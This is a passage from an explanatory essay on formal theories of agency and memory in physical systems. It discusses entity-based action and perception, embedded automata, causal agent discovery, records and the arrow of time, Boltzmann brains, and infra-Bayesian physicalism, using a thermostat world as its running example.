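- both entities occupy the same variables at time t;
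- everything else in the two worlds is the same at time t;
- the two entities differ at time t + 1.

This definition reflects the idea that we call an event an action when its causes are hidden inside something whose workings we can't see or don't understand, which is why we don't call a sunrise an action. An observer who is part of the surroundings is in the same state in both trajectories, so they can't predict which continuation will follow. If the observer had kept any trace of an earlier difference between the entities, the surroundings would differ too. The definition therefore captures unpredictability for every observer inside the world without defining what an observer is.

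Two continuations can differ in the values of the same variables or in which variables the entity occupies, as when a pattern could move in different directions. The agent-environment model allows only the first kind of difference, because its agent always occupies the same variables.

We can apply this to the thermostat's world of four digits (room, strip, register, relay). Suppose the world may start in any of its 16 states, and let the entities be all possible histories of the last three digits. The room is warm in both 1101 and 1111. One tick later, the thermostat's digits have changed from 101 to 111 in the first case and from 111 to 110 in the second, where the relay opens. The surroundings were the same but the continuations differ, so the thermostat acts. If we instead take the histories of the room as entities, the room never acts, because its next temperature depends only on the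 relay, which belongs to its surroundings. This is our first reason to prefer the engineer's description to the odd one in which the room is the agent, since bridge rules and Cartesian frames gave none.

It is a weak one, though, because the room and the strip taken together also act. The strip copies the room, and what it will copy can't be predicted from anything outside the pair. In this world, any group of digits can act if one of them affects another in the group. The room alone fails only because it stores nothing, and it would pass if its walls held the heat for a tick.

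The result also depends on the range of possible starting states. If the world could start in only one state, there would be only one trajectory and nothing would act. The alternative trajectories therefore come from differences in the starting state, as do the rows of the thermostat's Cartesian frame.

### Perceiving as being influenced

Perception gets a similar treatment. Biehl and Polani count every influence of the surroundings on an entity as a perception, so a knock on the head is as good as a sight. To find out what an entity perceives at time t, they proceed as follows:

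1. Collect all entities that share its past up to t and still exist at t + 1.
2. Sort these entities into branches according to their state at t + 1.
3. For each state of the surroundings that is compatible with at least one of these entities, compute the probability of each branch.
4. Group together the surroundings that give the same probabilities. Each group is one possible perception.

An entity perceives only what its own past does not already determine. At the first tick, the thermostat has two possible perceptions, because a warm room will bend the strip and a cold room will not. At later ticks it has only one, because the relay's previous position is part of the thermostat's past and already determines the temperature.

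Now suppose a draught sometimes cools the room even when the heater is on. The thermostat then perceives the difference between warm and cold whenever its relay was closed one tick earlier. But the draught also makes the room count as acting, because the room's surroundings no longer determine its next temperature. Biehl and Polani recognise that pure chance satisfies their definition of action. They expect a good entity set, or a future account of goals, to keep random events from counting as agents' actions.

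The third step also requires that two entities with the same past never occur in the same trajectory and later differ. Otherwise the branches are not exclusive and their probabilities need not add up. Biehl's integrated patterns do not meet this condition, but the histories of a fixed group of digits do, because each trajectory contains exactly one such history.

A noisy version of the two-digit world shows that what an entity perceives can depend on which alternative the theorist compares it with. At each tick the pair of digits stays as it is with probability 0.97 and jumps to each of the three other states with probability 0.01. One entity occupies the second digit at the first tick, the first digit at the next tick, and both digits at the last. At the first tick, its surroundings are the first digit. Biehl compared the entity with a single alternative that has the same past. The entity's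 own branch has a probability of about 98.97 percent if the first digit is 0 and about 1.03 percent if it is 1. Because the probability depends on the first digit, the entity perceives that digit. Using a different alternative changes the first figure only slightly, to 98.98 percent.

### Back to the usual loop

The perception-action loop is the standard way to represent an agent in a Markov chain. It consists of an agent's memory and an environment, each of which influences the next state of both. Environment states that have the same effect on the next memory state are grouped into one perception, and memory states that have the same effect on the next environment state are grouped into one action. Adding these groups to the model leaves the probabilities of the original chain unchanged. Once someone has drawn the boundary between the thermostat's memory and its environment, the engineer's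 labels more or less follow from the rules, with "warm" and "cold" as perceptions and "relay closed" and "relay open" as actions.

Biehl and Polani prove that this loop is a special case of their theory, in which the entity set contains all possible histories of the memory. Their perceptions then reduce to the usual ones, with one difference. The usual definition separates two environments if they would affect the agent differently in any memory state, while entity perception separates them only if they would do so in the agent's current state. A person with closed eyes therefore perceives less under entity perception than under the usual definition.

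An entity in the loop can act at time t exactly when the conditional entropy H(M_{t+1} | E_t) is greater than zero, where M is the memory and E the environment. This means that the present environment leaves some uncertainty about the entity's next state. Earlier work on autonomy called this property non-heteronomy. It is a sensible requirement for an agent, but an entity can meet it without affecting the environment. In the world of two constant digits, the first digit "acts" by keeping a value that can't be inferred from the second digit, even though it never changes itself or anything else.

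### What remains tentative

Biehl calls the definitions tentative for three reasons, one of which is a set of awkward cases. In some, entities skip a tick. In another, from the noisy world, two entities are identical at one tick, in identical surroundings, and occupy different digits at the next. The definition counts this as an action, but only noise can have caused it. The definition was motivated by the idea that such differences come from within the entity, or from chance of a kind that a good entity set would exclude. Biehl considers requiring that an entity's present state help determine its next one, adopting a stricter entity set, or accepting random events as a preliminary kind of action that becomes real action only when it serves a goal. Biehl finds a problem with each of these repairs and leaves the matter open.

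The thesis also leaves out phenomena that a definition of agents should allow, such as birth, death, growth and replication. Nobody has tested the definitions against clear cases, and neither of two possible tests is close to being carried out. In the first, which Biehl imagines, a good definition would use a formal model of a beaker of chemicals to predict the conditions under which a bacterium emerges. In the second, which is easier, it would predict which simulated worlds contain something that researchers find convincing as an agent.

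Biehl follows the common view that an agent is an entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals, but defines all of these except goals. Goals would have to connect the entity's perceptions to its actions, so that the sequence makes some sense. Without goals, the definitions cover things that influence and are influenced, which is a much larger class than agents.

### An automaton in a world larger than itself

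One can also start by placing an agent in a physical world and working out what follows. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) do this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* for worlds that are both universal and local. A universal world can carry out any algorithm from a suitable starting state. In a local world, the next content of each place depends only on a finite neighbourhood, by the same rule everywhere. The Game of Life has both properties. A cell's colour one step ahead depends on a 3 × 3 block of cells, and two steps ahead on a 5 × 5 block.

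An embedded automaton consists of three regions of this world, which hold its input x, its internal state θ and its output y. At each update, the output becomes π(x; θ) and the internal state becomes u(x; θ). The world's own rule carries out π and u, perhaps over many steps, without any additional laws. In a learning agent, x would be an observation, θ the parameters of a neural network, y an action and u the learning rule.

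Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent-environment model follows if, for some number of steps k, the content of the input region is the only thing outside the internal region that can affect it over k steps. The automaton then behaves as a policy with memory, and the rest of the world is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment whose hidden state responds to actions and can be observed only incompletely. The model that AIXI and its relatives assume thus follows from how influence spreads through space. The condition is strict, however. Influence in the Game of Life can travel one cell per step, so if an update takes a thousand steps, the input region will generally have to include everything within a thousand cells of the internal region.

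The automaton's size limits what it can do. An internal region of n black or white cells has at most 2^n states. If the input never changes, the internal state must start to repeat itself after at most 2^n updates, a bound that doesn't apply to the surrounding world, which can run any program. There are always patterns of input and output that the automaton can't produce. It also can't remember everything, because the number of possible histories keeps growing while the number of internal states stays fixed, so different histories must eventually leave it in the same memory state. In the agent-environment model, by contrast, a policy may depend on the complete history.

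An agent also can't perceive the physics that implements it at the finest scale and speed. An automaton has a minimum size, so it can't read or write arbitrarily small parts of the world, and each of its updates may take many steps of the world, so it will generally miss what happens between updates.

The construction relies on a researcher to name the regions, so it does not find agents. Nearly any finite patch of the grid, even one where nothing ever happens, would qualify as an agent if we count everything bordering it as input. But a glider would soon leave the regions assigned to it. To tell an agent from an empty patch, we need a criterion beyond inputs, states and outputs.

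### Beliefs and goals that fit the physics

Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose such a criterion in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes). They assume that we already know a system's physics completely, and ask whether its states can consistently stand for beliefs and its outputs for rational choices. Their approach differs from the intentional stance of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested treating a system as an agent if this helps us to predict it.

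They begin with a machine that has inputs, an internal state, and outputs that depend only on that state. An interpretation adds an imagined decision problem, with hidden states that produce the inputs and a reward to maximise. It also adds an interpretation map, which assigns to every machine state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states. There are two requirements:

- If an input takes the machine from m to m′, then ψ(m′) must be what Bayes' rule makes of ψ(m) after that input, allowing for the effect of the machine's action on the hidden state.
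- The output in state m must be the best action for someone who believes ψ(m).

The example uses a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine gives one output if m is below 0.1188 and the other if not. Suppose m is 0.5. In Sondik's problem, the hidden state after the resulting action is 1 with probability 0.45. Input 1 then has probability 0.9 if the hidden state is 1, and 0.4 if it is 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability after input 1 should be 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648. The machine's transition rule, which is defined without reference to hidden states, takes m from 0.5 to exactly 0.648.

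The hidden states and the rewards need not exist in the world. Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine, so the beliefs it assigns to the machine can be consistent and still false. This is an advantage over Cartesian frames, where whatever an agent observes is true. If the 1 in the thermostat's register is interpreted as the belief that the room was warm, that belief is false when the world began with the 1 already in place.

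But the two requirements exclude very little. For any deterministic machine, we can let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own state and reward whatever output the machine produces in that state. The machine is then always certain of the hidden state, updates correctly and acts optimally. Under this interpretation, the thermostat is an agent whose goal is to do what its wiring makes it do. We can use consistency to work out which beliefs and goals a system could have, but to choose among them we need a further standard, such as simplicity or a match with the system's actual surroundings.

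Biehl and Virgo don't claim to settle the general question. They define an agent as a machine paired with a decision problem, so one machine can be part of many agents. They also take the machine's boundary as given and require exact Bayesian updating, which few real systems achieve. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continues this line of research but interprets only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal state. This avoids questions about what physical states mean, but leaves open what a memory state represents.

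### Would it behave differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would switch to a different policy once its actions had different effects. This definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. We could credit the rock with the goal of stopping the water, but it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

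The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start to choose left. It would also do so if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice reversed most of its moves.

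Experiments like this can also show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. It responds to the cheese whether or not the cheese affects anything else. The procedure therefore labels the move as a decision and the cheese as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under assumptions including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can alter each mechanism at will. The theorem therefore applies to ideal agents, though the basic test makes sense for less perfect ones.

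The thermostat fails the test because, if someone turned its heater into a cooler, it would go on switching at the same readings and make the room colder and colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. A trained AI policy whose parameters no longer change generally fails for the same reason, while the training process that produced it passes. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Biehl and Virgo's definition ignores how a system came about, so it cannot make this distinction.

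The test is difficult to apply to a physical description because it needs two kinds of variables that physics does not distinguish. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as the mouse's move. Mechanism variables describe how one thing depends on another, such as the mouse's rule for choosing or the slipperiness of the ice. The thermostat's world, for example, has only four digits and four rules. To turn its heater into a cooler, we would have to change a rule, which in that world is a law of nature.

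Kenton and colleagues reply that repetition separates mechanisms from the object level. The mouse enters the same three squares again and again, and learns only from earlier rounds. A change that applies in every round is a change to a mechanism, because the mouse can adapt to it. A change in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, affects only the object level. We measure the mouse's rule by recording how often it makes each choice over many rounds.

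This reply is good but incomplete. It replaces an unexplained division with a difference between what stays fixed over many rounds and what varies within one, and a physical state can contain both. In the thermostat's world, we could add a fifth digit that records whether the device in the room heats or cools, and then no law needs to change. But someone still has to decide where one round ends and the next begins, and which variable in each round is the move. The reply also helps little with a choice that occurs only once. And the mouse must carry something over from earlier rounds, so the test depends on memory, which it does not define.

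### Does the answer depend on a frame of reference?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their test's results depend on the choice of variables. One of their examples is a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring. If the model includes the critic's estimates, the test finds two agents: an actor that tries to follow the critic's advice, and a critic that tries to make accurate estimates. If the model leaves out these details, the test finds a single agent that pursues reward. Both descriptions are accurate, and the number of agents depends on how much detail the model includes.

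*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends this dependence to all four of its conditions for agency. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. The source of an action depends on which causal variables we use, as with the actor and the critic. Goals are too easy to find, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be assigned the goal of doing so. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Separating meaningful goals from empty ones requires an additional principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

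The same goes for adaptation. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its relay responds to its readings, but it always follows the same rule, so in another sense it doesn't adapt. This explains much of the disagreement between the engineer and Kenton and colleagues. The engineer asks whether the output changes with the input, whereas their causal test checks whether the rule changes with the consequences.

 

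These examples support the view that agency depends on a choice of description. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* also makes the much stronger claim that this choice is arbitrary, but two descriptions can both be plausible without being equally good. The paper offers a philosophical argument and leaves a formal definition of reference frames, and a proof, to later work. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but physics has exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Agency has no comparable rules yet, although the relations between Cartesian frames are a start.

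Given the boundary around the strip, the register and the relay, physics establishes that the room's temperature affects what happens inside, and that the wiring would stay the same if the heater became a cooler. It does not establish which of these facts should decide whether the thermostat is an agent.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests, following Dennett, that we might select frames by how well they predict or explain. This would favour the engineer's description over the one in which the room is an agent, at least for people who want to know when the heater will switch off. But someone who knows the four rules and the current row of digits can already predict everything, so neither description helps them. This standard therefore brings an observer back into a description that was supposed to do without one, because how useful it is to see an agent in a system depends on what the observer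 knows and can compute.

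## When does a physical state count as a memory?

Several of the definitions so far use the concept of memory without defining it. For instance, the mouse on the icy floor can adapt only if it retains something from earlier rounds. An obvious proposal is that a physical state is a memory of an event if it carries information about that event.

### Memory as information

The usual measure is mutual information, which is the sum of two variables' entropies minus the entropy of the pair. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out a value. Suppose we run the thermostat's world many times, the room is warm in half the runs, and the register holds a copy of the room's earlier temperature. Each digit has an entropy of one bit. Only the combinations 00 and 11 occur, so one question settles both digits and the pair also has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information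 is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the copy is wrong at random in one run out of ten, the pair's entropy rises to about 1.47 bits and the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If a coin toss sets the register, the mutual information is zero.

If we define memory as mutual information, we can compute it for any region of the world without first deciding where the agents are. Alex Flint examined this idea in a sequence of posts on the accumulation of knowledge, which includes *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021). He imagines a computer in a shipping container that finds an object with its camera and stores the object's location. The mutual information between the computer's memory and the location rises, however the computer encodes it. But light from the object also strikes the computer's case, where it excites electrons and breaks chemical bonds. These changes also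 carry information about the location, so the definition counts the case as a memory of it, although nothing in the container can use that information.

Flint's other counterexample is a computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws up a circuit diagram. The computer seems to learn about itself, but the mutual information between any object and itself, even a rock, equals the object's entropy, so the measure shows no gain. This example is less troubling because we can compare the computer's memory with its processor, and the mutual information between those two parts does rise.

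The case is harder to explain away. One reply is that the system does hold knowledge at the level of single electrons, but that the traces disappear in any coarser description. That may be right, but then the level of description determines what counts as a memory, just as it determines what an agent observes in a Cartesian frame.

Mutual information is also poorly suited to identifying false memories. It is calculated from a distribution over many runs and doesn't depend on what a state stands for. A register that always holds 0 when a room is warm and 1 when it is cold has the same mutual information with the room's state as a register that does the reverse. We can therefore use mutual information to measure how much a kind of record reveals, but to call a particular 1 false, we also have to specify that 1 means "warm".

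### An observer made of particles

In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study what one physical system can learn about another by interacting with it. Their world consists of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum, that follow deterministic laws. The observers, which they call subjects, are made of the same particles. Two further choices turn a group of particles into a subject that can measure something.

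The manifest variable is a function of the subject's physical state, and its value is the subject's record. For example, the record may consist of the positions of the subject's particles but not their momenta. The subject then knows the same things in any two states with the same positions.

The ready state is the set of states the measuring device may be in before the interaction. The smaller this set, the more the subject knows about the device in advance.

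In the simplest version of the model, each position and momentum is 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0. The laws allow an interaction that adds the object's position to the device's position and subtracts the device's momentum from the object's momentum. Suppose the subject knows that the device starts at position 0 but doesn't know its momentum.

| | object's position | object's momentum | device's position | device's momentum |
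|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| after | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The record is the device's final position, 2. Since the device started at 0, the subject can infer that the object was at 2. The subject can also infer that the object is still there, because the interaction doesn't change the object's position. However, the object's momentum has changed by an amount the subject doesn't know.

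If the device had started at 1, the record would be 0, and the subject would wrongly conclude that the object was at 0. The interaction would have worked as before, so this false memory comes entirely from a false assumption about the device. If the device could have started anywhere with equal probability, every record would fit all three positions and the subject would learn nothing, because the unknown starting position would hide the object's position as a random key hides a message.

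### What an embedded observer can learn

Gonda and colleagues distinguish learning what state the object was in before the interaction from learning what state it is in afterwards. They also consider repeatable measurements, such as the position measurement above, which give the same result when performed again. What the subject learns from such a measurement about the object's past state remains true of the object afterwards.

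The table summarises their theorems. "Half" means the subject can learn at most half of the object's variables, and only ones that are compatible in a technical sense. The positions of all particles are compatible, but a particle's position and momentum are not.

| Known about the device | Subject's record | The object's past | The object's future | By repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
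| nothing | half its own state | half | nothing | nothing |
| nothing | its whole state | all | nothing | nothing |
| half | half its own state | half | half | half |
| half | its whole state | all | all | half |
| everything | either | all | all | all |

If the subject knows nothing about the device, it can't learn anything about the object's future. When position and momentum can each take three values, one particle has 9 states, and the object and device together have 81. If all 81 joint states are possible at the start, a reversible law leaves all 81 possible at the end, so every record occurs with every final state of the object.

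Not every record needs a device that starts in a known ready state. A subject can swap the device's state with the object's, and the device then holds a perfect record of the object's earlier state, whatever state the device started in. But the swap moves the information rather than copying it. The object now has the device's old state, so nobody can check the record against the object.

In the fourth row, the subject's record is its complete physical state, and the subject knows half of the device's variables. The subject could learn the object's exact past through one interaction and its exact future through another, but a repeatable measurement reveals at most half of the object's variables. This limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the world is classical and deterministic. It disappears if the subject knows the device completely, so it does not come from the laws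 alone. The proofs assume that the laws are linear and that the subject knows nothing about the object beforehand. A subject whose record contains only positions needs at least twice as many particles as the object to record the object's complete state.

No process in the model can make a ready state more informative. In earlier work, the same researchers suggested that a subject could check its own record first and go ahead only if the value was suitable. They have since withdrawn this idea, partly because making an interaction depend on the record can violate the laws of the model. Ready states must therefore come from outside the theory, perhaps from a very orderly early universe or a steady supply of sunlight. Everything the subject learns from a repeatable measurement depends on the device having been ready.

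The model takes several other things as given. The subject has to know which interaction took place and which states the device could have been in, but its record need not contain this information. The model also leaves out the choice of a measurement. The theorist chooses the manifest variable, which amounts to choosing the observation half of a bridge rule. Terris (2026), in *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics*, notes that quantum theory likewise doesn't settle which part of an observing system is its memory. Gonda and colleagues suggest that physics might single out variables whose values are stable and easy to copy, but don't develop the idea.

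### Why records are about the past

The thermostat's register seems to need no ready state, because the rules overwrite it. The rows 0000 and 0010 both lead to 0001, so the register's earlier value is lost. The known microscopic laws never merge two states of an isolated system. When a real device is wiped, something else must therefore end up in a state that depends on the old value.

In *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, Wolpert and Kipper (2024) call any system a memory if its present state provides information about the outside world at another time. They distinguish memories by what we need to know besides that state to obtain the information.

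If we know which program a computer is running, we can use part of its working memory to learn about the rest of the computer at another time. We can calculate forwards as well as backwards, so this kind of memory works for the future too. Climate forecasts from current observations are a less exact example. But we need to know a lot about everything that might interfere.

Footprints, photographs and impact craters need much less. Wolpert and Kipper's definition of this type has two main conditions:

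- If the device was in its ready state at the earlier time and is now in one of a certain set of states, its exact present state carries a lot of information about the world at that earlier time.
- If the device is now in one of those states, it was almost certainly in its ready state at the earlier time.

They prove that the present state alone then carries a lot of information about the earlier world. On a beach, the ready state is the smooth sand left by the last high tide, and the set of present states contains smooth beaches with at most one clear line of footprints. If we see such a line, we can infer that the tide smoothed the sand and that somebody then walked across it. This inference assumes that nothing unusual happened, such as powerful aliens arranging the sand.

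The second condition depends on the second law of thermodynamics. The tide turns many different patterns of sand into one, which lowers the entropy of the pattern. The entropy of the waves rises by more than this, so the total entropy of sand and waves rises. Since total entropy rises towards the future, the smoothing has to come before the smooth beach. A beach can therefore have footprints from yesterday but not from tomorrow, because recording tomorrow's would require waves that run backwards in time.

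Wolpert and Kipper developed this account partly in response to the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer. If we need to know that a device was ready, we seem to need a record of that, then a record that the device holding that record was ready, and so on. Albert and Loewer end the regress with the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the very early universe had very low entropy. Wolpert and Kipper are sympathetic, but they object that this explanation works only for systems whose entropy is rising, such as melting ice. Most things we learn from or about are on Earth, which takes in energy from the sun and stays at roughly constant entropy. In their account, only the process that prepares the device has to raise total entropy. The ready state itself can have very low entropy, like a flash drive full of zeros, or high entropy, like stones scattered at random on a cave floor, which would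 show that somebody had been there if they were later found spelling "Help!"

Every example of a detailed record that Wolpert and Kipper know of relies on the second law, but they did not prove that all such records need it. Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, argue that even a perfectly reversible memory has to follow the direction of rising entropy, because otherwise its state would have to be finely tuned to the system it records. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) is sceptical of such derivations and holds that the second law alone is not enough. Wolpert and Kipper's case for human memory is also indirect, since nobody knows in detail how brains store information. They argue that our memories are detailed and concern only the past, as we would expect if memories worked like photographs. This is plausible,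 but it uses the fact they want to explain as evidence for the explanation.

### A brain with no past

A Boltzmann brain shows what happens without an assumption about the device's earlier state. Particles in a gas at thermal equilibrium occasionally come together by chance into something orderly. Given enough time, they could form a brain that exists only for a moment but has exactly your present memories, including those of a childhood it never had.

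Such accidents are extremely rare, but an old argument makes them hard to dismiss. On Ludwig Boltzmann's account, the probability of a state rises exponentially with its entropy, so a present that arose by chance is far more probable than a real past with even lower entropy. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* concludes that, by this measure, fake records are much easier to produce than the events they appear to record. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) gives the example of a photograph of a birthday party twenty years ago. If the photograph arose by chance, there is no reason to think the party happened, because what happens next depends only on the present state.

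A Boltzmann brain can still meet Wolpert and Kipper's first condition, because if it had been in a ready state, we could infer a lot about its surroundings from its present state. It fails the second condition because its present state no longer makes an earlier ready state likely. The brain may be physically identical to yours for a moment, so nobody can tell its false memories from your true ones by the present state alone, just as with the thermostat that begins at 0010.

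Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, object that the case for being a Boltzmann brain undermines itself. It relies on our present data and the laws of physics, but we know the laws only through records of past experiments. If we trust those records, we are not Boltzmann brains, and if we don't, we have no reason to believe the laws, so the argument can't rely on them. They compare the argument to convicting a suspect on one video while ignoring a second one that clears him.

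This is a good reason to reject the argument, but it doesn't prove that our memories are reliable. *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) is more neutral. It treats the universe's entropy as a random process that looks the same in both directions of time. To predict anything from such a process, we first have to fix the entropy at some moment. If we fix it only at the present, entropy most likely rises in both directions from now, and we are probably Boltzmann brains. If we fix it only at the beginning of the universe, we get the Past Hypothesis and mostly reliable records. We could also fix it in the year 1000. Formally, nothing in the process favors any of these choices over the others. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that we have to choose using our data and our prior beliefs about the laws of physics.

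These theories therefore assume that memory is reliable. Natural selection may explain why our brains make the same assumption, as Wolpert and Kipper suggest, but that explanation relies on fossils and other records.

### Memory inferred from performance

An agent's behavior can also show that it has some kind of memory, if it succeeds at tasks that can't be done without remembering something. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of this for agents that see only part of their environment. Researchers had long known that an agent can act optimally if it tracks the probabilities of the hidden states. Nayebi asks when an agent has to retain this kind of information.

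Suppose a robot is looking at a closed box. In one history it saw someone put a key in, and in another it saw someone take the key out, but its last observation is the same in both. The robot must bet on whether it will see a key if it opens the box. The probability that it will is 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second. A robot in the same memory state after both histories has to bet the same way, perhaps with some randomness, so it wins half the time on average across the two. A robot that remembers which history occurred wins 90 percent of the time.

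Nayebi measures the shortfall as regret, which is one minus the agent's chance of winning divided by the best possible chance. For the forgetful robot, this is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. The general theorem covers bets where the probability is at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. Let q be the probability that the evaluation draws two histories which the agent's memory fails to distinguish, together with a bet that separates them in this way. Then the average regret over the two histories satisfies

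average regret ≥ q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.4 and q = 1, this gives the 0.44 from the example. If such cases make up only a tenth of the evaluation, the bound is about 0.044. Any agent that does better must distinguish at least some of the histories. The theorem also applies to agents that behave randomly or suboptimally.

The result depends on the tests, because an agent can do well without remembering anything if nearly all bets are close to even or the same answer is nearly always right. Even perfect bets don't show what probabilities the agent assigns, only whether each is above or below one half. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent's estimate is revealed by the point at which it switches to the lottery. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the mean squared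 error is at most 1/400, so the typical error is at most 0.05.

This approach avoids the problem of the computer case, because a trace counts as a memory only if the agent's choices depend on it. But it can miss memories that no test requires, such as a phone number that a person remembers for years and never dials. Flint similarly concluded that we can't define knowledge just by the actions it produces.

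The theorem also doesn't specify where a memory is. In Nayebi's framework, a memory is any function of the history that is sufficient to determine how the agent bets, so it could be the state of a few cells or of a whole body. The framework starts with an agent, its observations and its true history, so it can describe an agent that confuses two histories but not one whose memory state arose by accident. A commenter on a post about the paper, also called *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asked for a version of the theorems in purely physical terms, with only dynamics and statistical relations, which would be closer to what is needed for a third-person description.

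For the thermostat, we can locate the memory by hand. The rows 1101 and 1111 differ only in the register, but the relay opens only after the second, so the register must hold the information that determines whether the relay opens. We could confirm this by flipping the register and watching the relay. In a larger world, the same experiment would distinguish the computer's memory from the traces on its case, but not true memories from false ones. Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses a criterion about computations for that.

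## How can a belief about physics say which programs are running?

A true memory and a false one can be the same physical state, and the physical accounts of records can tell them apart only by assuming something about the past. Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts with the question of which programs the physical world runs, which doesn't mention records, boundaries or agents.

Kosoy and Appel's answer builds on the idea that a physical state fixes a fact about a program if the program's output could not be different while the state stayed the same. For example, suppose someone types 83 × 89 into a calculator and it displays 7387. If the product had been a different number, the display would have been different too, so the calculator's state fixes a fact about multiplication. A spoon lying next to the calculator would look the same whatever the product was, so its state doesn't fix that fact.

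The product of 83 and 89 can only be 7387, but someone who hasn't done the multiplication can't yet rule out 7487. The formalism works with this kind of ignorance.

### Ignorance as a set of distributions

An ordinary probabilistic belief is a single distribution, which assigns a probability to every event. Imprecise probability uses a set of distributions instead, so it can leave some probabilities unspecified. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and know nothing about another. Your set then contains every distribution in which the first coin lands heads half the time, whatever the second coin does. The upper probability of an event is its highest probability under any distribution in the set, and the lower probability is its lowest. For heads on the first coin, both are ½. For heads on the second, the upper probability is 1 and the lower is 0. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the option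 whose worst expected result over the set is best.

Kosoy told Filan that averaging the set into one distribution can spoil the agent's predictions even about the part of the world it understands. For example, suppose that in a stream of bits, the even-numbered ones are 1 with probability 0.6 and the odd-numbered ones are 1 with probability 1/3. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits and treats the odd ones as fair coin tosses by default. Hypothesis B wrongly treats the even bits as fair but is right about the odd ones. After 200 pairs of bits, the evidence will typically favour B by a factor of more than a thousand, so the agent ends up wrong about the even bits. If both hypotheses left the odd bits unspecified, only the even bits would count as evidence, and they would favour A. An agent inside the world needs such incomplete hypotheses because it is smaller than the world and can't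 model all of it.

### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

A computational universe assigns an output to each program in a finite list. If one program tests whether 91 is prime and another tests whether 97 is, and each outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, there are four computational universes. Only one is correct, because 91 = 7 × 13 and 97 is prime, but an agent that has not done the divisions has to consider the others too. Some programs never halt and so have no output, but Kosoy assigns them one anyway. This does no harm, because nothing that happens can contradict the invented output.

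Each hypothesis also needs its own set of physical states, where a state can be a complete history of the world. One hypothesis may describe the world as a grid of cells and another as quantum fields, and neither has to include a translation of its states into anyone's observations.

A physicalist hypothesis is an imprecise belief about pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. If you run a program on a reliable computer without knowing the result, you are uncertain about both the program's output and the number on the screen, but you rule out every pair in which the two differ. To find out what would happen if the output were 0, you keep only the distributions in the belief that give output 1 a probability of zero, and see what they imply for the screen.

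The agent learns these links between programs and physics, so nobody has to write them by hand. It starts with a prior over many hypotheses, which include all sorts of links or none, and uses evidence to narrow them down. The prior should favour simple hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel did not define it explicitly, although Kosoy told Filan that constructing one similar to Solomonoff's would not be hard.

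### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and adds a third item to each pair, the set α of computational universes that the physical state leaves open. If a program has the same output in every universe in α, the physical state fixes that output, and the program is realised.

In the thermostat's world, we can treat the relay's rule as a program that takes the strip and the register as inputs and outputs the relay's next position. Each of the four possible inputs has two possible outputs, so there are 16 possible tables. Suppose a hypothesis contains the rules for the other three digits but leaves this table open. The world begins at 0001 and goes through 1001 to 1101. In the first two of these rows, strip and register were both 0, and each time the relay was closed at the next tick. A different output for this input would have changed the history, but the outputs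 for the other three inputs could be anything. So α contains the eight tables that close the relay when strip and register are both 0, and the history realises the program on this input only. Once the world has completed its full cycle, all four inputs have occurred and α contains a single table.

In this example we can read α off the rules. The general definition also has to work when chance is involved. Let y be a computational universe and x a physical state. A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transformed belief if it meets two conditions:

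- y is always a member of α;
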